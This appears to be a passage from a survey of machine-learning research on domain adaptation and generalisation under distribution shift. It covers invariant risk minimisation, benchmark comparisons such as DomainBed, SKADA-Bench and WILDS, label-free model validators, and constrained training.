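When a new scanner arrives during an outbreak, the label frequencies and the appearance of each class both change. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) allows for this with a weaker assumption, called generalised label shift. This holds when there are learned features whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains, even if the raw inputs look different.

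For each class, any classifier that uses these features has the same error rate in both domains. If it errs on 2% of healthy patients and 5% of ill ones, its target error lies between 2% and 5%, whatever the label frequencies. Because the overall feature distributions can differ, unequal label frequencies no longer impose a lower bound on error.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for such features by assigning a weight to each source class and aligning the weighted source with the target. They update the weights during training using Lipton and colleagues' estimator. This addresses unequal class frequencies, but the weighted source can match the target overall without matching it within each class.

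In an example from Zhao and colleagues, shifting the inputs makes the features match perfectly but reverses the labels. A classifier with no source errors labels half of the target as 1. The estimated weights are all exactly 1, which is correct, but every target prediction is wrong.

Conditional adversarial networks, which Long and colleagues introduced in 2018, are designed to match classes across domains by giving the domain classifier the network's predictions as well as its features. They multiply every feature by every predicted class probability, so with 256 features and 31 classes the domain classifier receives 7,936 numbers. It can then more easily detect differences between the domains within a predicted class, such as differences between the images classified as monitors. One version gives more weight to examples with confident predictions, since those are more likely to be right.

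The predictions replace the missing target labels, and they can be wrong. They add no information about the target beyond what the features contain, because the network computes them from the features. If the feature distributions already match exactly, the joint distributions of features and predictions match too. Conditioning on predictions can therefore help a weak domain classifier find differences, but it can't detect the reversal in Zhao's example. Matching within the true classes would detect it, but that requires target labels.

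Class-conditional matching can be inappropriate even when the true labels are known. Suppose the ill patients in the target have more severe pneumonia than those in the source. Useful features will then be distributed differently within that class in the two domains, and forcing the distributions to match could remove information about severity.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues made this distinction precise. They showed that, for the best source classifier on a given set of features, target risk equals source risk plus one term for the change in how labels depend on features and another for the change in feature frequencies. DANN is designed to reduce the frequency term but ignores the label term, which nobody can measure from unlabelled target data. With several labelled source domains, however, a learner can at least measure how the relationship between labels and features varies across those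 domains.

### Looking for a rule that holds in several domains

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) build a domain generalisation method on this idea. Their motivating example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If most training photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, the classifier may learn to recognise the background and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the relation between grass and cows varies, which is a reason not to rely on it.

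They explain why causes should be more reliable with a simple regression. Let $X_1$ be a cause of the label and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

The domains differ in $\sigma^2$. The best predictor from both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 when $\sigma^2=10$ and 0.95 when $\sigma^2=20$. The best predictor from $X_1$ alone is always $X_1$. A broken instrument that sets $X_2$ to a million doesn't affect this predictor, while the error of any predictor that uses $X_2$ can grow without limit.

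More generally, a label's direct causes predict it in the same way in every domain if the process that produces the label stays the same. Alignment would be a poor way to find $X_1$, because the variance of $X_1$ differs between the domains and matching the feature distributions would therefore penalise it, even though it is the right feature.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every source domain $e$:

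$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every }e$$

For squared error and the usual classification loss, this means that the average label for a given feature value is the same in every domain where that value occurs. Checking the condition exactly would require solving a separate training problem for each domain at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself and add a penalty with weight $\kappa$:

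$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\kappa\left\|\nabla_w R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\right\|^2\right]$$

The penalty is zero when no small change in the overall scale of the predictions would reduce the loss in any domain.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on coloured digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but 25% of labels are flipped at random. Each image is then coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. So a classifier can do better in training by using colour than by using shape.

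| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM learned to rely mostly on shape, although colour was not labelled as misleading. This was a clear success, but the problem was built to match the method's assumption.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that class-conditional matching could also solve this problem, because the digits and the label frequencies are the same in all three domains. It would fail if one domain had more nines, since the images labelled 1 would then look different even though the rule had not changed. IRM allows such changes, but the error of a classifier that follows the same rule everywhere can still change with the mix of cases, as it did with groups A and B.

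### How many domains are enough

Two training domains were enough for the coloured digits, where only one misleading feature mattered. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. In the linear case, the paper proves that the best predictor based only on invariant features solves the IRM problem if and only if the number of training domains exceeds $d_e$.

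With fewer domains, misleading features can combine into one that looks invariant. Suppose there are two domains and two background cues with equal noise. In the first domain, the cues average 2 and 1 for positive examples and −2 and −1 for negative ones. In the second, they average 1 and 2 for positive examples and −1 and −2 for negative ones. These changes show that neither cue is invariant on its own, but their sum averages 3 for positive examples and −3 for negative ones in both domains. A classifier that uses the sum meets the IRM condition and does better in training than one that ignores both cues. It could fail badly in a new domain where both cues reverse. A third training domain in which the cues' averages for positive examples did not add up to 3 would show that the sum is not invariant.

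Photographs can differ in hundreds of ways that happen to correlate with the label, while a dataset usually has only a few domains. Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier theorem also requires the number of domains to grow with the size of the problem. They hoped that fewer domains would often be enough in practice.

For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs resembling the training domains and all features elsewhere, as ERM would. With 100 environmental features, it can use only invariant features on all but about four in a million training inputs, and its IRM penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different test domain, it behaves like ERM on almost every input, and its error exceeds about 97% if the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough.

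The result shows that a low IRM penalty can't rule out such a predictor, though not that ordinary training would find one. The guarantee therefore has to come from something else, such as a limit on the complexity of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several related methods, including one that penalises differences in risk between domains.

### The gap between IRM and its penalty

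The practical penalty checks less than the original condition requires. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, demonstrate this by reducing the coloured digits to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. With the error rates used by Arjovsky and colleagues, the linear version of IRM behind the penalty finds the right predictor. The result changes when shape disagrees with the label in only 10% of cases, and colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training domains and 90% in the test domain. The table gives half the mean squared error, with labels coded as −1 and 1:

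| Predictor | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version does worse than ERM in the test domain because errors can cancel. In the second training domain, when shape and colour both indicate a positive label, the average label is 0.93 and the predictor outputs 0.96. When shape indicates a positive label and colour a negative one, the average is 0.50 but the output is 0.29. The first output is too high and the second too low, so changing the overall scale would not help. The original condition would require each output to be correct separately.

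ERM and both versions of IRM still give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the harm is in the predictions' confidence. Kamath and colleagues show that even infinitely many training domains don't always fix the problem. They also find that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant in the full distributions may not look invariant in a finite sample.

### Using several sources and unlabelled target data

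Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, combine several labelled sources with unlabelled target inputs. They assume that hidden variables generate the inputs and that a causal graph connects these variables to the label. Covariate shift corresponds to a change in the label's causes, label shift to a change in the label itself, and conditional shift to a change in its effects. Their method allows any of these changes.

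They first prove that if the source domains vary enough, a learner can recover the variables relevant to the label, up to an invertible transformation. These variables are the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. In a picture of a horse, the shape of the head might be a cause, since it helps define the label, while a saddle is an effect, since it is there because of the horse.

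Recovering this group as a whole is often not enough for adaptation. If the label frequencies change, for example, the learner needs to know which features are effects of the label and have an unchanged distribution within each class. Ng and colleagues therefore separate the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, and they show that this can identify the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the target.

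The first theorem requires at least $2n+M+1$ suitably different domains, where $n$ is the number of hidden variables and $M$ is the number of direct links in the graph. Four hidden variables with four links would need 13 domains, but PACS, the image benchmark from which Ng and colleagues take the horse example, has only four. They report better results than existing methods on real data, but those results can't be credited to the theorem where its conditions don't hold.

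### Which shifts occur in real data

Researchers need target labels to find out which assumption fits a real shift. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) use such labels to explain why a model performs worse on the target. They define a shared distribution of inputs that are common in both domains, then reweight the data to estimate the model's error on that distribution under each domain's labels.

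Suppose a model's error is 10% on the source and 22% on the target. On the shared inputs, it is 12% with source labels and 19% with target labels. The 12-point rise then has three parts:

- 2 points come from inputs that are familiar but harder.
- 7 points come from changed labels given inputs.
- 3 points come from inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

More data from unfamiliar kinds of input might remove the last part, but not the 7 points due to changed labels. Cai and colleagues applied this method to predicting employment from census data, and used it to help explain why some adaptation methods failed to improve satellite image classification.

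*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu et al., 2023) reports a larger study of natural shifts and introduces the WhyShift benchmark. The study covered five tabular datasets and 86,000 model configurations, and the most common kind of shift was a change in labels given inputs. This is strong evidence against assuming covariate shift by default for such data. For example, two people with the same age, education and occupation can have different incomes in different places because the table leaves out local wages. Adding a column for local wages might supply the missing information, but weighting or aligning the existing inputs can't.

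The finding may not apply to images. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when people label a picture by looking at it, the distribution of labels given inputs is often stable, which would help explain why ordinary training does so well on these tasks. They expect more trouble when the label comes from elsewhere, such as an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result.

Causal methods look for the part of the labelling rule that remains stable, so they might seem well suited to cases where the rule changes. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. For each task, they compared models trained only on the features that plausibly influence the label with models trained on all features.

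Nastl and Hardt found that models using all features were more accurate than models using only causal features in every task, in the original domain and in the new one. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. They also tried causal methods for domain generalisation, which did no better than standard models trained on the same causal features. Their choice of causal features involved judgement, but the results still held when they checked for misclassified variables.

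### When causal knowledge helps

Researchers who work on causal methods have a reasonable explanation for these results. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that ordinary training frequently beats invariance-based methods in realistic tests, because the source domains usually don't reveal which features are invariant and because invariant features may predict poorly in the target that matters. Benchmarks measure performance on a few actual shifts, so they don't test the protection that causal predictors give against the worst possible shift.

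Their example, loosely based on skin cancer, has two causes of the label and two symptoms. Both causes and one symptom shift by $t$ standard deviations of their noise, while the other symptom keeps the same relation to the label. The expected squared errors on the target are:

| Features used | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
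| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using all features is best for shifts below about 1.2, and it beats using only the causes up to about 2.4. If most natural shifts are moderate, that would explain the results of Nastl and Hardt, though their results don't establish that this is the reason. The table also shows that restricting a model to causes can waste information, because a symptom is useful as long as its relation to the label is stable.

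It is hard to know which symptom is stable. Suppose the learner has two source domains that differ only in the first cause. The model with all four features then looks invariant across the sources, so IRM selects it, and its target error grows without limit as $t$ increases. An older method, invariant causal prediction, keeps only the features found in every set that passes its invariance test. It would keep only the first cause and miss the second, so its target error also grows without limit.

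Kostin and colleagues therefore use a few labelled target examples to choose between candidate sets of features. Their method trains one linear model per set on the source and discards those that are much worse than a model trained on the target labels alone. It then combines the remaining models, drops those far from the combination, and repeats. If the best candidate is accurate and beats the others by a margin $\Delta$ in target risk, the method needs on the order of $1/\Delta$ labels to match that candidate, plus a minimum that depends on the number of features. Choosing the model with the lowest error on the target sample can require about $1/\Delta^2$. For a margin of 0.05, that is 20 labels instead of 400, ignoring constants.

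They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $1/\Delta$ target labels, the excess risk can still be of order $\Delta$, even with unlimited source data. Large shifts make the choice easier because they widen the gap between stable and unstable models. In simulations of the four-feature example, four target labels were often too few at medium shifts, while eight gave much lower error.

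Real data can also violate the assumption that a suitable set of features exists. When Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, the invariance test rejected every candidate set. They attribute this to the many unobserved variables that affect the genes. So they had to consider all 512 possible subsets and use the target labels to choose among them.

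## Comparisons with ordinary training from 2020

Papers that introduce an adaptation method usually report that it beats ordinary training. From 2020, researchers checked such results by running many methods with the same networks, data and tuning budget. The gains shrank, and they depended heavily on how each study chose among its trained models.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite for domain generalisation, with nine methods and seven image datasets. Two datasets contain handwritten digits that were artificially coloured or rotated. The others contain photographs and artwork, including pictures from wildlife cameras. They used each domain in turn as the target and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and target, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

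They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** picks the settings that work best on average when one training domain is held out, then retrains on all of them.
- **Target labels** picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. A real learner can't do this, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid way to benchmark. Researchers call it the oracle.

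The table shows average target accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and five of the other methods. Class-conditional DANN aligns the features within each class.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
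| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

None of the eight specialised methods beat ERM by more than one point under any model-selection rule. With training-domain validation, ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They credit a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. They acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same treatment, although the eight methods in DomainBed received it and gained no clear advantage over ERM.

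On the coloured digits, the results depend heavily on how models are selected. Averaged over the three possible target domains, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when models were selected using target labels. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. Selecting for accuracy in the training domains favours models that rely on colour, so IRM may well have produced better models that weren't selected. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ERM even with selection on target labels.

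Leave-one-domain-out validation lowered ERM's average by 3.2 points, although it might seem to imitate the real problem better. About 2.5 of those points come from the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

### Aligning training domains with each other

DomainBed doesn't test DANN in its original role. Without target inputs, DANN can only align the training domains with each other. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, examine when this is justified. Building on earlier work, they prove a bound for several sources $P_i$ with fixed weights $\varphi_i$ that add up to 1:

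$$R_T(h)\le\sum_i\varphi_iR_i(h)+\tfrac12\min_{Q\in\mathcal O}d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(Q,T)+\tfrac12\max_{i,j}d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_i,P_j)+\sum_i\varphi_i\lambda_i$$

Here $\mathcal O$ is a set of reference distributions, such as all mixtures of the sources, and $\lambda_i$ is the joint error for source $i$ and the target. DANN reduces the third term, the largest distance between any two sources. But as the sources move together, the set of distributions near them can shrink, and the target may end up further from that set. This increases the second term, which the learner can't measure without target inputs.

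For example, suppose the training hospitals' scanners differ in brightness but not in contrast. Aligning their images trains the network to ignore brightness, which helps if the new hospital's scanner also differs in brightness. If the new scanner differs in contrast instead, alignment will not have trained the network to ignore that difference.

Sicilia and colleagues therefore add a step that keeps the sources diverse while DANN aligns them. Their argument assumes that the joint errors stay small when the features change, but the 2019 results cast doubt on this.

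### A reality check for adaptation

In unsupervised domain adaptation the learner does have target inputs, so alignment should have a better chance. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested methods from 20 papers and some simple baselines on 19 transfers. One transfer was from MNIST to MNIST-M, and the other 18 were between domains within Office or within Office-Home. For those 18, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the source before adapting it. They tried 100 random settings of each method per transfer for each of two choices of layer to adapt, then averaged five runs with the best settings.

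Many methods improved on source-only training when their settings were chosen using target labels. On Office, source-only training averaged 81.3%, DANN 86.7% and the best method 88.7%. On Office-Home, the averages were 62.6%, 65.7% and 69.8%. Even with this tuning, seven of the 29 methods and combinations did worse than source-only training on Office-Home.

The advantage of newer methods was also much smaller than published results suggested. The table gives the lead of the best method on the transfer where that lead was largest:

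| Comparison | Average in papers from 2021 | Musgrave and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Office, lead over source-only | 26.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Office, lead over DANN | 15.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Office-Home, lead over source-only | 32.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Office-Home, lead over DANN | 20.3 points | 7.9 points |

A likely reason is that papers seldom rerun the baselines, so they compare a carefully tuned new method with old results. Musgrave and colleagues also looked at how 49 papers from major conferences had chosen their models. Of the 35 papers with official code, 30 used all the target labels to choose models, and two more used some of them. Six papers described a label-free rule, but the code for five of them used target labels. Much of the published evidence for unsupervised adaptation therefore came from experiments that used target labels.

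### Choosing a model without target labels

Practitioners must choose the weight $\kappa$ on alignment, the learning rate, the layer to align and when to stop. DANN's target accuracy can rise and then fall during training while source accuracy keeps improving, so stopping at the wrong time can greatly reduce target accuracy. In ordinary training, practitioners would make these choices using held-out labelled data. Unsupervised adaptation has no target labels, so they need a substitute score for target accuracy, which researchers call a validator.

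Each of the usual validators has an obvious way to fail:

- **Source accuracy** ignores the target altogether.
- **Importance-weighted source accuracy** needs support overlap and good weights. Deep embedded validation (DEV) computes the weights from learned features and adds a correction to reduce variance, but this correction can make the score arbitrarily large.
- **Reverse validation**, which Ganin and colleagues used for the Amazon reviews, requires training a second model to adapt back to the source.
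- **Soft neighbourhood density** (SND) rewards features that lie close to many others. A network that maps the whole target to one point gets a high score.
- **Information maximisation** rewards confident predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. If $p_j$ is the vector of predicted probabilities for target input $j$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty, the score is

$$H\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p_j\Big)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m H(p_j)$$

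In Zhao and colleagues' example, perfect alignment reverses the labels, so a confident classifier gets every target prediction wrong but still receives the highest possible information maximisation score. Reverse validation also fails if adapting back uses the same features, because the wrong target labels then produce a classifier that is perfect on the source. By the same argument as in the impossibility theorems, no other label-free validator can do better without further assumptions.

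Real validators also performed badly. Musgrave and colleagues used three of them to choose among all methods and settings on 11 transfers, after discarding any model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. The models chosen using information maximisation were on average 14 points less accurate on the target than the best available, and those chosen using DEV were 15 points less accurate. By comparison, the best method's average lead over DANN was two points on Office and four on Office-Home.

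SND did far worse. On each of the 11 transfers, it picked a model whose target accuracy was no better than guessing, for example 3.2% with 31 classes. These models had passed the source-accuracy test, so their source error was close to that of ordinary training. This shows how little a low source error guarantees about target accuracy once a network has adapted its features.

### A million checkpoints

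In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) followed this up with a benchmark of ten methods, 31 transfers and a million saved models. They added DomainNet126, which contains clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. They also proposed a validator that clusters source and target features and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted labels.

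For each method, they found the validator whose ranking of models best matched target accuracy. Using it instead of target labels still cost between 1.7 and 6.3 points on average. The table averages their results over the 12 transfers in each collection:

| Method | Office-Home, target labels | Office-Home, best validator | DomainNet126, target labels | DomainNet126, best validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
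| Source only | 63.0% | 63.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| MMD | 66.9% | 63.3% | 56.2% | 50.3% |
| DANN | 68.1% | 63.5% | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| Minimum class confusion | 71.4% | 68.2% | 61.6% | 60.9% |

DANN's gain of 6.9 points on DomainNet126 disappeared because the best validator for DANN was source accuracy, which was highest for the source-only model. The same happened on MNIST-M, where DANN could reach 92.2% but the validator selected the source-only model, which scored 57.6%. In these cases the selected model was no worse than the source-only model, but a user would have trained hundreds of networks without any improvement.

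Minimum class confusion kept nearly all of its gain on DomainNet126. It penalises a network for splitting its predictions on target inputs between classes and doesn't align the domains, so its success is evidence for using unlabelled target data rather than for reducing the discrepancy. But it isn't reliable on every dataset. On MNIST-M, its chosen models averaged 49.9%, below source-only training.

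These figures are slightly optimistic because Musgrave and colleagues used target accuracy to match validators to methods. A user with a new task would have to assume that the same pairing works.

The obvious alternative is to label some target data. In their 2021 paper, Musgrave and colleagues object that any such labels should go into training, which makes the problem no longer unsupervised. But they also point out that using an unreliable validator wastes time and money that could be spent on labelling. Even a small labelled sample could prevent the worst choices of model. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen labelled examples has a standard error of four percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate similar methods but precise enough to detect a model that performs at chance.

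### Text, tables and brain signals

Most of these comparisons used images. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested 20 methods that don't train a deep network on 51 transfers from eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. They chose settings using label-free scores, then measured final accuracy on separate test data. For images and text, the inputs were mostly features from pretrained networks.

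They also simulated four kinds of shift, so each method can be compared with its assumptions. The table shows two of these simulations and three real datasets. The conditional shift here changes the inputs within each class.

| Method | Simulated label shift | Simulated conditional shift | Newsgroup posts | Amazon reviews | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 85% | 66% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
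| Kernel mean matching | 85% | 64% | 70% | 57% | 52% |
| CORAL | 70% | 76% | 73% | 70% | 62% |
| Linear optimal transport | 73% | 76% | 82% | 70% | 61% |
| Class-regularised optimal transport | 58% | 81% | 97% | 68% | 52% |
| Trained on target labels | 93% | 82% | 100% | 73% | 64% |

Class-regularised optimal transport nearly matched training on target labels under the simulated conditional shift, but lost 27 points under label shift. Such a loss is expected when a method forces the distributions to match even though the label frequencies differ. On real data, it gained 38 points on newsgroup posts but did worse on Amazon reviews, where Lalou and colleagues report that the label frequencies change.

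Reweighting methods mostly performed about the same as source-only training. Even under simulated covariate shift, which they are designed to handle, they barely improved a flexible classifier. They did improve a linear one, which fits the theory that weights matter most when the model is too simple for the data.

Only a few methods were dependable. CORAL and linear optimal transport had the best average ranks across the real datasets, and both make only simple linear changes to the data. Lalou and colleagues recommend such methods when the kind of shift is unknown. They may be safer partly because they have fewer ways to rearrange the classes and fewer settings to get wrong.

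Among the scores that need no target labels, reverse validation correlated best with target accuracy, at 0.71. The correlation was 0.56 for importance-weighted accuracy and at most 0.06 for SND, DEV and prediction entropy. Even for the two best scores, a value close to 1 could correspond to a target accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%. For some methods, choosing without target labels lowered accuracy by up to ten points.

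Lalou and colleagues also ran several deep methods on four of the datasets. DANN gained five points on handwritten digits, two on Office and one on Office-Home, but on brain signals its accuracy fell from 54% to 41%. Minimum class confusion gained eight points on digits, six on Office and eight on Office-Home, and lost one on brain signals. They chose the score for each method using average target accuracy, as in the study of a million checkpoints, so these results are also somewhat optimistic.

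### Shifts from real applications

Many image benchmarks use shifts that few people face in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons could label a few. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) instead built *WILDS* from shifts that occur in applications, such as tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras.

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2022) added unlabelled data to the benchmark. They tested methods that align domains, train on their own predictions, or first learn features from unlabelled data. All of these had limited success compared with ordinary training, even on this more realistic data, although realistic shifts may be harder for any method to correct.

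Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods in *RLSbench*, a benchmark with more than 500 pairs of domains containing images, text or tables. They varied the label frequencies while the inputs within each class also changed. Failures were more widespread than earlier benchmarks had shown, because those benchmarks mostly kept the label frequencies similar.

They also found a partial remedy. During training, they balanced the classes, using predicted labels for the target data. Afterwards, they adjusted the classifier to the target's estimated label frequencies. This often improved existing methods by 2 to 10 points when the frequencies changed a lot, and made little difference when they didn't. Some of the failures therefore happened because the methods didn't account for changes in label frequencies, which is a correctable problem.

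### The case for the methods

Some gains from adaptation are large and repeatable. Musgrave and colleagues' own version of DANN raised accuracy on MNIST-M from 57.7% to 93.8%, a larger gain than in the original experiments. In Lalor and colleagues' experiments, all four alignment methods also improved results on real gamma-ray measurements. These results show that alignment can work, though in both cases the researchers had target labels available when they chose their models.

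Another fair objection is that averages combine different kinds of shift. A method designed for one kind shouldn't have to help with the others, and the simulations in SKADA-Bench show that the same method can be excellent for one kind and harmful for another. But users often can't tell from unlabelled data which kind of shift they have, which weakens the objection.

Shared default settings may also limit some methods' performance, as Musgrave and colleagues concede. They used the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule for every method, and the same learning rate for every part of a network. Better defaults could widen the differences between methods when target labels guide the choice. These defaults would help a real user only if they also worked on new tasks without further tuning.

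### Graph data and pretrained networks in 2026

Some of the largest recent gains are on graphs, where the examples are nodes connected by links. In *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 adaptation methods with an ordinary graph network on 16 transfers between citation, airport, blog and streaming networks. They report Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight.

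Two older alignment methods beat source-only training on all 16 transfers. One of them raised the score from 32.7 to 70.4 on the transfer from European to Brazilian airports. But one newer method, designed for changes in both links and label frequencies, scored 6 to 15 points below source-only training on all six citation transfers.

Liu and colleagues' method averaged 67.7, compared with 46.3 for source-only training. It combines an aligned graph network with a plain network that learns only from source labels and ignores the links. Adding the plain network raised the aligned network's score by 8.2 points on airports and 10.6 on blogs, while an improved way of sampling nodes for alignment added only 0.24 points on average. So a good part of the gain on airports and blogs came from a component that doesn't use the target during training.

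For each transfer, Liu and colleagues tried 96 training configurations and four ways of weighting the two networks. They selected models by Macro-F1, which is also the measure they report. If they used target labels to calculate it for selection, their results are comparable to those Musgrave and colleagues obtained with target labels, and a user without target labels should expect lower scores.

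Pretrained networks haven't removed the difficulty of choosing settings without target labels either. Musgrave and colleagues used them in their studies for Office and Office-Home, and DANN still lost most of its advantage there without target labels. The cone-beam CT results of Miralles and colleagues are more encouraging, because a wide range of settings came close to the best one, so even a poor validator would lose little performance. None of the large comparisons shows that alignment reliably beats source-only training when the choice of settings matters and there are no target labels to guide it.

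## Target accuracy gained through better source models, from 2020

Alignment methods reduce the discrepancy between the source and target distributions and assume that source error stays low, but their penalties often raise it, which can cancel the benefit. A better source model often has higher target accuracy too, even though the shift is unchanged. This helps explain why ordinary training did so well in the large comparisons.

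### Penalties that raise source error

Sener and Koltun examined published results on WILDS for CORAL, which in domain generalisation aligns the source domains with each other. CORAL had a smaller gap between source and target performance than ERM on seven of nine tasks, but ERM had the better target score on seven. Reducing the gap lowers target performance if source performance falls by more than the gap does. For example, a model with 80% source accuracy and a 5-point gap has 75% target accuracy, while one with 90% source accuracy and a 10-point gap has 80%.

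They therefore minimise the penalty only among models that are already optimal on the source:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\hat R_S(\theta')$$

A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, so the penalty can still be used to choose between them. Finding the exact minimum is unrealistic for a neural network, so Sener and Koltun settle for a point where the gradient of the source loss is zero. They prove that training still converges to such a point if the average update at step $t$ differs from the source gradient by at most $D/\sqrt t$. Their method searches within that distance for the update with the lowest penalty. With $D=1$, the allowed difference falls from 1 at the first step to 0.01 at step 10,000, so training approaches ordinary ERM. To keep the search manageable, the only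 choice for each parameter is whether to follow the source gradient or step the opposite way.

The table gives source and target scores for four of the seven WILDS tasks tested. Each task has its own measure, and higher scores are better.

| Task | CORAL, source / target | Constrained CORAL, source / target | ERM, source / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 18.4 / 17.9 | 28.3 / 25.8 | 27.8 / 27.2 |
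| Tissue slides | 95.4 / 59.5 | 95.5 / 75.2 | 93.2 / 70.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 43.5 / 32.8 | 48.1 / 34.6 | 47.0 / 31.0 |
| Code completion | 70.6 / 65.9 | 75.4 / 68.3 | 75.4 / 67.9 |

The constrained version had a better target score than plain CORAL on all seven tasks and than ERM on five. On molecules, excess source risk explains the result well, since the source score rose by 9.9 points and the target score by 7.9. On tissue slides, source accuracy barely changed while target accuracy rose by 15.7 points, so something besides lower source risk must have helped. Results on that dataset also vary by several points between runs.

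On DomainBed, the constraint raised the average accuracy of three methods by 0.7 to 2.1 points. It slows training because each update needs a separate gradient for every domain in the batch. On tissue slides, one pass through the data took 72 minutes instead of 19. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) splits the error of domain generalization algorithms into components to show which factors cause poor performance.

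The constraint can also exclude the right model. On the coloured digits, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a model that ignores colour has excess source risk and the constraint rules it out. Sener and Koltun acknowledge this and limit their method to problems with no trade-off between source and target performance.

### Accuracy on the line

If source and target performance usually rise together, the simplest way to improve target performance is to train a better source model. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They evaluated 204 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. One of these was ImageNetV2, a new test set whose creators followed the original collection procedure. All 78 models with ordinary training did worse on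 the new images, although people do about equally well on both sets.

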